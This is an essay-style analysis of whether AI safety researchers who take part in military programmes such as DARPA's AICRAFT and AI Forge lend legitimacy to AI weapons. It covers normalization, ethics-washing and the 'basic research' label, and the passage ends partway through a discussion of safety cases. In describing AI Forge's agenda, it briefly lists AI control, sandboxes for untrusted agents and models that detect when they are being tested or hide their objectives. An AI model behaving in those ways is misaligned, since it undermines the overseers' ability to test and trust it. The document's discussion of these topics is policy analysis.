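# Does Working with Militaries Legitimize AI Weapons? The Ethics-Washing Argument against Safety Researchers Taking Part

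## What the dispute is about

Armed forces pay for research into making AI systems reliable and controllable, and they ask specialists to do it. People disagree about whether those specialists should accept. Part of the dispute is over whether the work makes military systems safer or merely easier to use. The rest is over the effect of a respected researcher's involvement, whatever the researcher builds. Critics say such involvement makes AI weapons look normal and respectable, and weakens campaigns for a ban. Others answer that refusal leaves the same programmes to people who care less about safety.

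A small case from March 2026 has most of the elements of the dispute. AE Studio, a software firm, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), inviting researchers with risky ideas that they had no time or money to test. The money came from DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds early and speculative research for the US military. Under the project, called AICRAFT, AE Studio would pick six researchers and run a two-week pilot with each. Each researcher would work about two hours a week and receive a $1,000 stipend, while the firm's engineers would spend sixty hours or more on the experiments. AE Studio would then recommend promising pilots to DARPA for a possible three-month extension.

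AE Studio presented AICRAFT as, to its knowledge, the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment community. Nobody was asking for a weapon and the sums were very small, but AE Studio said that success could open the way to government funding on a scale that private donors cannot match. On that account, the participation of alignment researchers would matter in itself, apart from what their pilot projects found. One commenter objected to the post on the grounds that a safety forum should not help a military with recruitment. A reply argued that the military would build its AI anyway and build it worse.

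AE Studio also uses such ties as a credential. It lists DARPA and the AI company Anthropic as collaborators in its alignment research. On a page for government customers, it offers to turn that research into national security systems and displays badges to show that official procurement marketplaces have approved its work for contracts.

### AI Forge

AICRAFT was a trial, while AI Forge, which DARPA announced in June 2026, is a national programme. DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of American basic research, and works on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government's standards institute. NSF describes three areas of research. Researchers in interpretability try to make the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Those in AI control look for tools that keep a system within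 bounds and supply evidence that it stays there. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly while someone deliberately attacks it.

AI safety researchers already study all three areas. DARPA's official report, *AI Forge*, sets out fifteen research challenges, five in each area, and much of it could be the agenda of a safety team at an AI company. It covers goal misgeneralization (a system learns something in training that fails badly in a new situation), models that detect when they are being tested, and sandboxes for agents that aren't fully trusted. But the customer here is DARPA, which starts from AI's entry into "warfighting functions" and wants systems that can act faster than traditional human oversight allows. DARPA argues that it should fund this research because the problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them.

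In the report, DARPA also settles some questions before researchers are involved. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data after deployment, which gives an enemy a way to corrupt them. DARPA states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers for methods to close the security holes rather than for their view of that judgment.

The terms are generous by academic standards. In a request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more for a project of up to twelve months. GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform, gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first round on its site, *About AI Forge*. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents and must give at least a fifth of their time. Teams should release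 their results under permissive open-source licences, so civilians could use them too. A Pentagon press release of October 2026, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge in a list of joint interests with the National Science Foundation.

No one appears to have received an award yet. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. It also reported that the first application round had closed and the next had no date. In late October, DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, reported nearly 130 responses to the request for information and mentioned no awards.

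AI Forge has a public list of institutions but no visible research yet. The list includes Harvard, Yale, MIT and Berkeley. The number of institutions is so close to the number of responses that being listed may mean little more than that a university replied. Still, anyone who looks at the list will see well over a hundred universities, many of them famous, alongside the military sponsors.

Military programmes can also lend credibility to their participants. DARPA tells AI companies that the programme is a way to "expand national security credibility". That June, a LessWrong post titled *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared DARPA's call. Its introduction recommended the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use, which a critic would count as the harm.

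### The terms

Safety researchers work to make AI systems reliable, controllable or aligned with human intentions. Participation means paid or advisory work for an armed force or its contractors, including research they fund, so an AICRAFT pilot and an AI Forge grant both count. Abstention means refusing such work, alone or with others. The armed force is most often that of the United States, and "the Pentagon" means the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War.

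Legitimization happens when a programme becomes more acceptable because of the standing of the people who join it, whatever they build. Normalization is a slower process in which a practice people once thought objectionable comes to seem ordinary. Ethics-washing is an accusation that someone is using the language or the people of ethics and safety to avoid scrutiny or binding rules, without accepting real constraint. A military office that hired safety researchers and let them stop a deployment would therefore not be guilty of ethics-washing, though their presence might still legitimize the office.

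Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would provide what a person withholds by refusing to take part. People usually consider it for skill, but it also applies to reputation, and the two can differ. A contractor may find another competent engineer within weeks but fail to find another well-known one.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that governments and experts have not agreed on a definition. Real weapons are hard to classify under any definition. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone used in Ukraine, falls just short of the one above because a person selects the target, though the drone can carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. "AI weapons" is a looser term that includes systems like the Bumblebee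 that leave some decision to a person.

The main disagreement over rules is whether to improve military AI or forbid part of it. A responsible-use framework is a set of non-binding principles that assume armed forces will use AI and try to improve how they do it. A binding prohibition is a treaty or law that forbids some or all autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy does not forbid autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 requires both to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Transformer reported in early 2026 that 130 countries had in some form supported a legally binding instrument, and that the United States, Russia and Israel had not. Such an instrument might regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, so at most 130 countries had declared support for a prohibition.

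### Three separate claims

The worry about reputation contains three claims that are easy to run together.

- Participation normalizes AI weapons. When safety researchers work for armed forces, their colleagues and students, and perhaps later the public, come to see such weapons as an ordinary thing for decent people to help with.
- Participation lends credibility to programmes. Legislators, recruits or allied governments trust a particular project more because respected people have joined it.
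- Participation weakens campaigns for a binding prohibition. Governments can point to safety work as a substitute for a ban, and experts who might have argued for one have a reason to keep quiet.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. AI Forge might gain much credibility from its universities without changing public opinion about weapons, since few people would connect an interpretability grant with a drone. AI weapons might become ordinary because soldiers use them every day in Ukraine, without anyone lending them credibility. A campaign for a ban might fail because powerful states oppose it, in which case the conduct of a few hundred researchers would hardly matter.

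These claims also need different evidence. For normalization, a critic has to show that attitudes shifted over time and that the shift had some link to who took part. For credibility, a critic need only show that people judge the same programme more favourably when a respected name is attached. The claim about campaigns is the hardest to support, because a critic has to identify a government, negotiator or campaigner who behaved differently as a result of researchers taking part.

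None of the three requires the researcher's work to be bad. In April 2024 the US Air Force publicized tests in which AI flew a fighter aircraft, the X-62A. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, though according to Edwards Air Force Base they did not need to. The base also said that high risk and the lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of such flying. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said, "We've fundamentally changed the conversation by showing this can be executed safely and responsibly."

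Suppose that a well-known safety researcher had designed the means of disengaging the AI. The pilots would be safer for it. The record of safe flights would then help the Air Force to argue for more such aircraft, but it would help just as much if an unknown engineer had done the design, so that part is an effect of the work. Legitimization would begin when the Air Force put the researcher's name in its announcement and a member of Congress, who would otherwise have asked for an outside review, decided that the name was assurance enough. One piece of work would have produced a better aircraft and a programme that faces fewer questions. (Valpiani was speaking of his own programme, and his remark is no proof that anyone outside it changed their mind.)

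### How much reputation each kind of work lends

How much a job adds to a project's reputation has little to do with how much labour it involves. An anonymous engineer can make a large difference to a system while adding almost nothing to its respectability. In AICRAFT, the firm's engineers would work most of the hours, but an outsider who heard about a pilot would probably hear about the researcher and DARPA.

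Funded research lends more legitimacy, largely because universities advertise their grants. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026), a University of Maryland news article, reports that Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist there, has joined a five-year, $7.5 million project with Pentagon funding. The project aims to combine machine learning with logical reasoning, and Maryland will receive up to $1.4 million. It is basic research, and the team will test its software on autonomous systems and emergency response, among other applications. The article mentions a named professor, the promise of more dependable AI and the Department of Defense within a few paragraphs, although the audience for university news is not large.

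In larger programs, the institution's name lends more legitimacy than any individual's, because outsiders can see it in the program's title and few of them could name any of the participants. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, a partnership between the Department of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has involved more than 150 faculty, researchers and students in over 20 projects since 2019, with Air Force staff on every team.

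Public advice goes further because advisers are offering their judgement. Someone who sits on a panel and signs its recommendations vouches for them. AI Forge came close to this at the January 2026 workshop where its challenges took shape. DARPA says that eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies took part and reached consensus. Its report gives the impression of expert agreement but does not name the companies, so readers cannot hold any particular company to it.

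A named partnership probably lends the most legitimacy, since each side appears in public as the other's collaborator. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes a partnership between the Air Force and the Stanford laboratory of Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on aeronautics. They tested an AI assistant that helps pilots diagnose problems and respond in an emergency. Hardly anyone would object to that aim, so working on it with Stanford is good publicity for the Air Force, which republished the university's article on one of its own sites.

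Companies enter such partnerships on a much larger scale. In 2026 the Department of War named eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose AI systems or computing resources it would bring onto its classified networks. The list did not include Anthropic, which had fallen out with the department that February over limits on the use of its models.

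## The case that taking part makes AI weapons normal and respectable

A researcher may refuse military work out of worry about what happens to a profession once military grants are ordinary, or about what outsiders conclude when they see trusted people in a military programme. A researcher can have either worry without believing that one grant will put a weapon in the field.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), two AI researchers in Montreal, presented *The implicated scientist* at a workshop of ICLR, a major AI conference. They advise their colleagues to avoid military funding and collaboration where possible, including for basic research. They argue that military money for basic research brings universities and armed forces closer together and makes the relationship normal. Knowledge and people then pass between them more easily, which they say deepens academics' role in developing weapons.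 On this view, a grant can do harm even if nobody uses its results, because the relationship outlasts the project.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia admit that refusal is easier for some than for others. A tenured professor has more freedom than a junior researcher, and international students may run extra risks if they protest. As alternatives they suggest civilian science agencies, professional societies, foundations, companies with an ethical mission and crowdfunding. These sources would have a lot of money to replace. They cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95 per cent of the federal total. That figure covers all such spending, not only university grants. They recommend that researchers who can't avoid military money examine closely what their work contributes to military aims and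 consider ways to sabotage those aims through collective action.

### How contact becomes routine

Military work can become normal in a department without anyone changing their mind about killing. The first person to take a military grant probably has to explain it to colleagues, but the tenth doesn't, and by then the department may depend on the money. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, report that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon. In debates about the ethics of this funding, people in its School of Computer Science have distinguished weapons research from everything else. They counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" work because the university had not itself built weapons onto it. A rule like that can stay in place for years while the work it permits moves closer to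 combat.

Pentagon officials listed training students "for the defense workforce" among their aims in a 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which pays university scientists for ambitious research. Students who join a funded laboratory learn from people who find the funding unremarkable, and students who object to it will probably apply elsewhere. After a few years, everyone in the laboratory may be comfortable with military work without anyone having been persuaded.

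Conferences and forums also adapt. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia give the example of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones. Its chief scientist used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory, and its researchers have co-authored papers at major AI conferences. Reviewers presumably judged those papers on technical merit, as they should, but a student reading the conference programme still finds a drone manufacturer listed alongside universities.

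By this stage, objectors rather than participants have to explain themselves. They are now criticizing the source of their colleagues' salaries and perhaps of a supervisor's grant, and may look eccentric for doing it. The discussion under AE Studio's AICRAFT post was a very small example. One commenter objected on principle, while others asked who would choose the proposals and who would own the code. A reply accused the objector of putting moral purity ahead of reasoning about consequences.

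Safety researchers are less to blame for making military AI normal than the argument suggests, at least for AI as a whole. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia themselves recount that the Pentagon has paid for AI research since the 1960s, so one more grant can hardly make the practice normal. The argument is more plausible for alignment research, a much younger field in which AE Studio could present AICRAFT as DARPA's first direct engagement with the community.

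A student may be comfortable with a DARPA stipend and still find autonomous weapons horrifying. For AI weapons to become normal in this way, people's comfort with the funding has to spread to what armed forces do with AI, and Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia offer no evidence that it does. The acknowledgements in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* suggest that closeness to military money can produce critics instead, though one paper doesn't settle much. Widder and colleagues thank Carnegie Mellon, with some irony, for the enthusiastic support for the military that largely inspired their paper, and Gururaja discloses that military funding partly supports his work, though not this project.

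### The oil company at the environmental conference

The commenter who objected to AICRAFT compared AE Studio's post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for more "environmentally friendly" extraction. The commenter granted that the company could no doubt use the expertise, but asked whether that was the purpose of the conference.

The comparison works well as a point about venues. Organizers who let a recruiter in treat recruiting as a proper use of the gathering, which gives the recruiter a little standing even if nobody signs up. The comparison also shows why better engineering wouldn't persuade an opponent of war. Oil does much of its damage when customers burn it as intended, so cleaner drilling leaves most of the problem in place. Similarly, making a weapon more reliable may well spare bystanders, but it doesn't help the people the weapon is aimed at.

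The comparison fits the audience less well. People at an environmental conference broadly share a purpose that the oil company works against. Readers of an alignment forum share a concern about AI systems that don't do what people intend, but many of them may not object to armed forces. The commenter, who was open about being strongly anti-war, conceded that most participants might disagree.

The products also differ. A better way to drill helps only drillers, but a method for catching AI systems that hide their objectives would be useful to hospitals and banks as well as armies, provided that someone publishes it. AE Studio promised participants a final report in its post, and one reader asked what hurdles a researcher would face before publishing. A closer parallel might be an oil company that pays for research into detecting leaks, which benefits everyone who owns a pipe and brings the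 company good publicity. Whether an environmentalist should help then depends a good deal on how much that publicity is worth.

### How a name vouches for a programme

A safety researcher's participation reassures people who can't judge the programme for themselves. A legislator voting on funding for an AI weapon can't inspect the software, and secrecy may prevent even an expert from doing so. She has to rely on what she can see, including who has joined. She finds a researcher known for worrying about dangerous AI unusually good evidence that the programme is sound, because she assumes that such a person looked into it before joining, would have refused if it were reckless and would leave if it became so. If those assumptions are right, she has less need to ask questions herself.

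Taking part in a military programme may not mean that a researcher approves of it. A researcher in AICRAFT would spend a few hours on one pilot project, which is no basis for an opinion on anything else DARPA does. They might join only because nobody else would pay to test their idea, and few people would notice if they quit a two-week pilot. People could therefore take the researcher's name as an endorsement of work the researcher never examined. This strengthens the case for refusing, because someone with real authority inside a programme at least knows what they are endorsing. The argument is weaker in one respect, since few legislators will ever hear about such a short pilot.

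Outsiders may also rely on experts more than they need to. Schwarz argues in *On the new demise of ethics* that military ethics has come to resemble engineering. She says planners treat the civilian harm an attack may cause as a quantity to calculate, and the moral problem begins to look so technical that only "savvy experts" could be trusted with it. If she is right, a citizen who might once have called a weapon wrong now feels unqualified to say so, and asks whether the proper experts are involved. She writes about styles of moral reasoning and does not discuss safety researchers who join military programmes, so her essay supports this argument only indirectly.

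Researchers can also signal disapproval publicly by refusing to take part. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher who takes no military money, accepts that military agencies fund some virtuous research. He turns down even that funding because he regards refusal as a testimony and, as Trinity News quotes him, "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he took only the good grants, onlookers would have to study each one to find out what he thought.

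Kuipers's refusal is informative because so many others accept. By the same reasoning, acceptance is informative only where many people refuse, though refusers don't usually draw this conclusion. A programme therefore gains most from a researcher's name while participation is still unusual, and the name gradually loses value if military work becomes routine. The first few alignment researchers to work with DARPA have much more credibility to lend than the hundredth.

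All of this depends on real audiences reasoning as the imagined legislator does.

### The shelter of basic research

AE Studio replied to the commenter that AICRAFT falls under category 6.1, the Pentagon's budget category for basic research, which it described as the same category as NSF grants. DARPA funds more applied work separately, under categories 6.2 and 6.3. AE Studio concluded that even someone who shared the commenter's values had no reason to oppose the project unless they wanted all basic alignment research to stop.

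Widder and colleagues examined how the Pentagon uses this category. They started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants database, in which agencies invite researchers to apply for funding. Of these, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense. They kept the 7,187 that were in PDF format, which dated from late 2007 to late 2023.

Nobody could read all of these closely, so they used three computational tools to find the ones worth reading. They built a searchable database. They grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, to find programmes that the Pentagon repeats. They also fitted a topic model, a statistical method that sorts text into themes based on which words tend to occur together, and chose forty themes. They read and interpreted the selected documents themselves to reach their findings.

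The Vannevar Bush call of 2024 is their clearest example. Officials advertise "blue sky" research and define basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but add that it must be "related to long-term national security needs". The Army Research Office asks for work on laser sensing and mentions that armies could use it to help aim artillery. In another call, officials offer basic-research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and describe how that work could move on to applied funding.

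Widder and colleagues conclude that the "basic research" label draws researchers into military thinking, because applicants who want the money have an incentive to describe their problems as the Pentagon sees them. They say it also gives researchers "moral wiggle room". A scientist who thinks of the work as basic can think of it as unconnected to any use, including killing, and so avoid moral questions they would otherwise have to face.

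In light of this, AE Studio's defence looks incomplete. Nothing suggests that it misdescribed the budget category, and a 6.1 project may involve exactly the work that a civilian agency would support. But the Pentagon's definition includes a condition about national security, and AE Studio made the military purpose plain in its own announcement, telling researchers that DARPA had set a goal of "military-grade AI" and that armed forces need reliable systems before they can deploy them. Basic research can later become useful to an army, so the budget category can't settle whether an opponent of war should help.

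The category matters even less for reputation, since someone who hears that alignment researchers are working with DARPA is unlikely to learn the project's budget code. The label may even increase legitimization, because it makes participation acceptable to people who would refuse a weapons project, and their involvement would impress outsiders most.

Widder and colleagues also find a pattern in the calls that they name the "one small problem" caveat: officials praise a technique, concede a flaw and then ask for research to fix it. Until about 2020 the Pentagon was wary of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. In a 2018 call, officials wrote of its "crippling fragility", and several calls excluded it altogether. Soon afterwards officials were describing AI as inevitable while listing much the same weaknesses. In a 2022 call, DARPA described trust in autonomous systems as key to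 the department's success in adopting them. Safety researchers are the obvious people to hire for problems like these. Hiring them might lead outsiders to think that competent people are dealing with the remaining problem, whether or not they solve it. Widder and colleagues do not study that effect, but their evidence shows why the Pentagon would have work for safety researchers.

The study's main weakness is that it covers what the Pentagon asked for, which is a poor guide to what scientists did with the money. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative and say that investigating the contracts granted would deepen it. They don't count how many of the 7,187 documents mention the battlefield, so a reader can't tell how typical the quoted ones are. The claim about shelter goes further beyond the evidence because it concerns what scientists think, which they would have to ask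 scientists to find out. Some applicants may let the national security language steer their research, while others may add it to their applications and do the same research as before.

Researchers who refuse military money for basic research can still help the military by publishing their results. In Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars*, an astrophysicist remarks that most colleagues would not work on a project with a direct application to war, but that the military can take whatever they publish. An alignment researcher who does the same open research with a foundation's money gives DARPA the same results, so refusing withholds only the researcher's association with the military. For published research, the case for refusing therefore rests heavily on claims about normalization and credibility, which Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia leave untested.

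### Norms that arise from practice

Scholars of international relations have a more developed account of how weapons become normal, one that has little to do with reputation. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) defines norms as standards of appropriate behaviour. Other scholars in the field mostly study how these standards emerge from public argument, in which campaigners persuade governments and governments negotiate treaties. Bode and Huelss argue that norms also arise from practice, meaning the patterned ways armed forces develop, test, train with and use weapons.

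Their account is based on a distinction between fundamental norms, such as human rights, which concern right and wrong, and procedural norms, such as efficiency, which concern what works inside an organization. An armed force adopts a weapon because, for example, it is faster or keeps soldiers out of danger. Its staff repeat the procedure for using it until it becomes routine, and rival forces copy it for fear of falling behind. When lawyers and diplomats eventually take up the subject, they face a practice that was adopted because it was useful and that many people already regard as right.

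Bode and Huelss think this has already happened with drones. American forces used them widely while lawyers still disputed whether the strikes were legal, and the promise of precision and of safety for American troops became a public justification. In a 2013 poll they cite, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets "deemed a threat to the US".

Later work applied the idea to human control. For decades, armed forces have used air defence systems that identify a target and ask a person to approve the attack. Bode told Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that the person may have as little as ten seconds, hardly enough to check anything independently. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, found that such routines have made a reduced human role seem "appropriate" and "normal". She also found that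 diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ignored these systems, treated them as a separate matter or approved of them, rather than examining them critically. According to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a summary of her project's findings, some states held the systems up as "best practices".

This research supports refusers on one important point: a weapon can become acceptable without anyone winning an argument for it, so people who wait for a public debate may wait too long. But the practices that Bode and Huelss describe are those of armed forces, mostly at sites closed to the public. An air defence operator gets used to approving targets by doing it repeatedly, whether or not an alignment researcher has accepted a grant. Bode and Huelss's theory therefore makes normalization more credible, but it also implies that researchers play a smaller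 part in it.

Military practice can also work against autonomy. Bode and Huelss point out that armed forces depend on control, so handing attack decisions to software is controversial among officers too. The US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them.

Bode told Ruigrok that policymakers and designers need to realize that they "are actors in this process", because their choices about technology affect what people come to accept. Someone who refuses military work can take that as a warning to stay out, but someone considering a military job could as easily take it as a reason to be present when engineers decide how much control to leave to people. Bode herself has served on a Dutch-funded commission on responsible military AI. She still hopes for binding international law, but thinks that even a treaty would need new practices in defence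 ministries, military training and industry standards to work in practice. Someone would have to work with those institutions to develop these practices, which is difficult if everyone who cares about human control refuses to deal with them.

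## The charge that safety research serves as ethics-washing

The term "ethics-washing" comes from disputes over civilian technology in 2018 and 2019, and several participants have described them.

### Ethics in place of law

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, who used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner criticizes governments as much as companies. He argues that policymakers agree something must be done about technology but can't say what, and that ethics gives them an easier answer than legislation. In this role, he says, ethics is the new "industry self-regulation".

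His company example is Google DeepMind. On a conference panel, a member of its ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was then facing a scandal because the health data of 1.6 million people had changed hands without a legal basis. She blamed the British government for that.

His government example is the European Commission, which planned to base ethical guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so Wagner asks why the Commission didn't just call for it to be enforced. People can go to court when their rights are violated, but not when ethical guidance is breached. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but didn't say when it would follow. Wagner concludes that the guidance would become binding only after enough people had violated it.

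He doesn't think ethics is worthless, and he sets six minimum conditions for taking an ethical scheme seriously. Its owners must involve outsiders early and regularly, allow independent oversight, explain their decisions, and justify a stable list of standards. They must also not let ethics replace human rights, and must state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. His short essay relies on a few examples in which talk of ethics and avoidance of law occur together, but it doesn't establish that the talk helped anyone avoid the law.

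### The red lines in Brussels

The guidelines that worried Wagner appeared in April 2019. A group of 52 experts, including the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had written them for the Commission. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta report Metzinger's account of what happened inside the group.

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were asked to define red lines, things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After holding workshops, they drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and instead presents "concerns" and "tensions" to weigh.

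Industry had enough members in the group to do this. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members and their lobbying associations three more, while only four members were specialists in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, supports Metzinger's account and says that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, had the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the account comes from those who lost the dispute.

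The High-Level Expert Group on AI gave up less on autonomous weapons than the story suggests. In its public draft of December 2018, the group already listed them as a "critical concern" rather than a red line, and said that members disagreed about the whole list. It feared an uncontrollable arms race but noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. It backed a European Parliament resolution that called for a common, legally binding position. The group kept that support in its final guidelines, and Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reports that it extended to an internationally negotiated, legally binding ban.

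The red line against research on autonomous weapons disappeared, then, but support for a treaty survived. This matters a good deal for participation, because scientists would have been expected to stay away from research that crossed a red line, whereas a treaty is for governments to negotiate.

Some academics, as well as industry, wanted deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people. The academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in, and only a hint of it remained in a footnote.

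Metzinger defines ethics-washing as companies taking part in an ethical debate in order to postpone or prevent legislation. The expert group was also supposed to advise on regulation, but it had suspended that work in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment and agrees with his remarks about "ethical white-washing". His agreement is hardly independent, since he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group didn't adopt.

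Metzinger also objected to the idea of trustworthy AI. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he says that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy government with good, robust AI can behave unethically more effectively. He wasn't writing about armed forces in particular, but an opponent of military safety research could make the same argument.

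Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. When Forschung & Lehre (2021) asked him whether insisting on ethical standards had been a mistake, he said the basic European idea was right. But he and Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, criticized the Commission's subsequent plans for AI in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, asking in the introduction whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf. In 2024 the EU adopted a binding AI law that bans some kinds of social scoring and exempts military systems. In Europe, then, the ethical debate may have delayed legislation but didn't prevent it.

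### A partnership in which academics had no power

Rodrigo Ochigame spent fourteen months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame describes "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy that used universities to gain respectability.

Ochigame describes three ways governments could respond to a technology. They could rely on voluntary principles, pass moderate laws that require technical adjustments and hardly affect profits, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose bans, and research on making systems fairer supports that position. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and several other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for milder legislation that would require tests for bias. The debate over autonomous weapons is similar, with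 responsible-use frameworks as the milder option and a binding prohibition as the stricter one.

Ochigame's best evidence comes from the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. The Media Lab was a member. In late 2018, the Partnership's staff drafted a statement to a California judicial body about software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues had studied such tools and concluded that courts shouldn't use them, but the draft treated the tools' faults as technical problems that better data could solve.

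One colleague wrote in an internal email that the membership of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union ended up "serving a legitimating function", because the non-profit members had no power. Ito complained privately that "they water down stuff we try to say". After criticism, the staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame points out that this was an easy concession because none of the large companies in the Partnership sold the software. The group urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the Media Lab stayed.

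These emails are unusually good evidence about legitimization because insiders wrote them at the time. But they show only what members believed their presence was doing. Ochigame doesn't report that any Californian official trusted the statement because MIT belonged to the Partnership.

Ochigame also traces the same people's ties to the Pentagon. In November 2019, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, chaired by a former head of Google, recommended ethical principles for military AI. The board called the Pentagon a "deeply ethical organization" and cited academics whose work Ito's fund had sponsored. MIT had also given input. The board avoided the word "fairness" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage over its enemies, and said that some systems would be "permissibly and justifiably biased" to target combatants better.

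Ochigame treats that phrase as damning, but any weapon that distinguishes combatants from civilians is biased in this sense, and the laws of war require that distinction. Ochigame's better objection is that principles for using AI well leave out the possibility of prohibiting some uses, such as targeted killing by drone. Someone who helps write those principles accepts that omission, or at least appears to.

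The charge of ethics-washing doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith, so a safety researcher's good motives don't answer it. Ochigame believes that Cynthia Dwork, a founder of research on algorithmic fairness, had honest intentions, although her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because it would help the firm avoid regulatory trouble.

### When the charge goes too far

These stories do not prove that every ethicist who works with a company or a ministry is there for show. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that companies use the language of ethics to support deregulation and self-regulation. But she thinks the backlash has produced a fault of its own, which she calls ethics bashing. In her view, critics trivialize ethics and moral philosophy by equating them with devices such as ethics boards, self-governance schemes and stakeholder groups,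 so when a board turns out to be useless, they treat moral reasoning as useless too.

Ochigame's own story supports her argument. Ochigame and colleagues did their research against risk scores inside Ito's group. That research was ethical work, and it gave them grounds to say that the Partnership was wrong. Someone who had dismissed all sponsored ethics beforehand would have had to dismiss that research too.

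People can make the same mistake about safety research. If an interpretability researcher shows that a model's explanations of its decisions are unreliable, the result is right or wrong regardless of who paid for it. It might even be the best argument against deploying the model. But Bietti's reply doesn't defend a sponsor who pays for the result and then ignores it, which is what critics of military programmes mostly fear.

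### How a safety case changed its meaning

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute apply a version of the charge to AI safety itself. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organizations of "safety revisionism". They say that these groups have taken terms from safety engineering and loosened them, which makes it easier for armed forces to adopt unproven systems. (In 2019 Ochigame had listed AI Now among the institutes with some funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, which evidently didn't make it gentle with the industry.)

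Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard of comparison from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished the size of a risk from the amount of risk that a society will accept. Engineers can estimate the size, but how much to accept is a public decision because it depends on what people value. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts make this decision for the public. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI developers now both estimate the risks and decide how much risk is acceptable.

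Their most detailed example is the *safety case*, an engineering term for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Regulators often use it to decide whether to approve the system.

Suppose engineers have designed a device to shut down a nuclear reactor when its cooling fails, and someone else has already decided how reliable it must be. Khlaaf and Myers West give a standard scale for such requirements, the Safety Integrity Levels. At level 3, the device may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times it is needed, and level 4 is ten times stricter.

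The engineers then look for everything that could go wrong. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. They can also go through the device part by part and ask what would happen if each one broke. They change the design where needed and collect evidence that the finished device meets the required level. If a regulator finds a gap in the argument, the reactor doesn't start.

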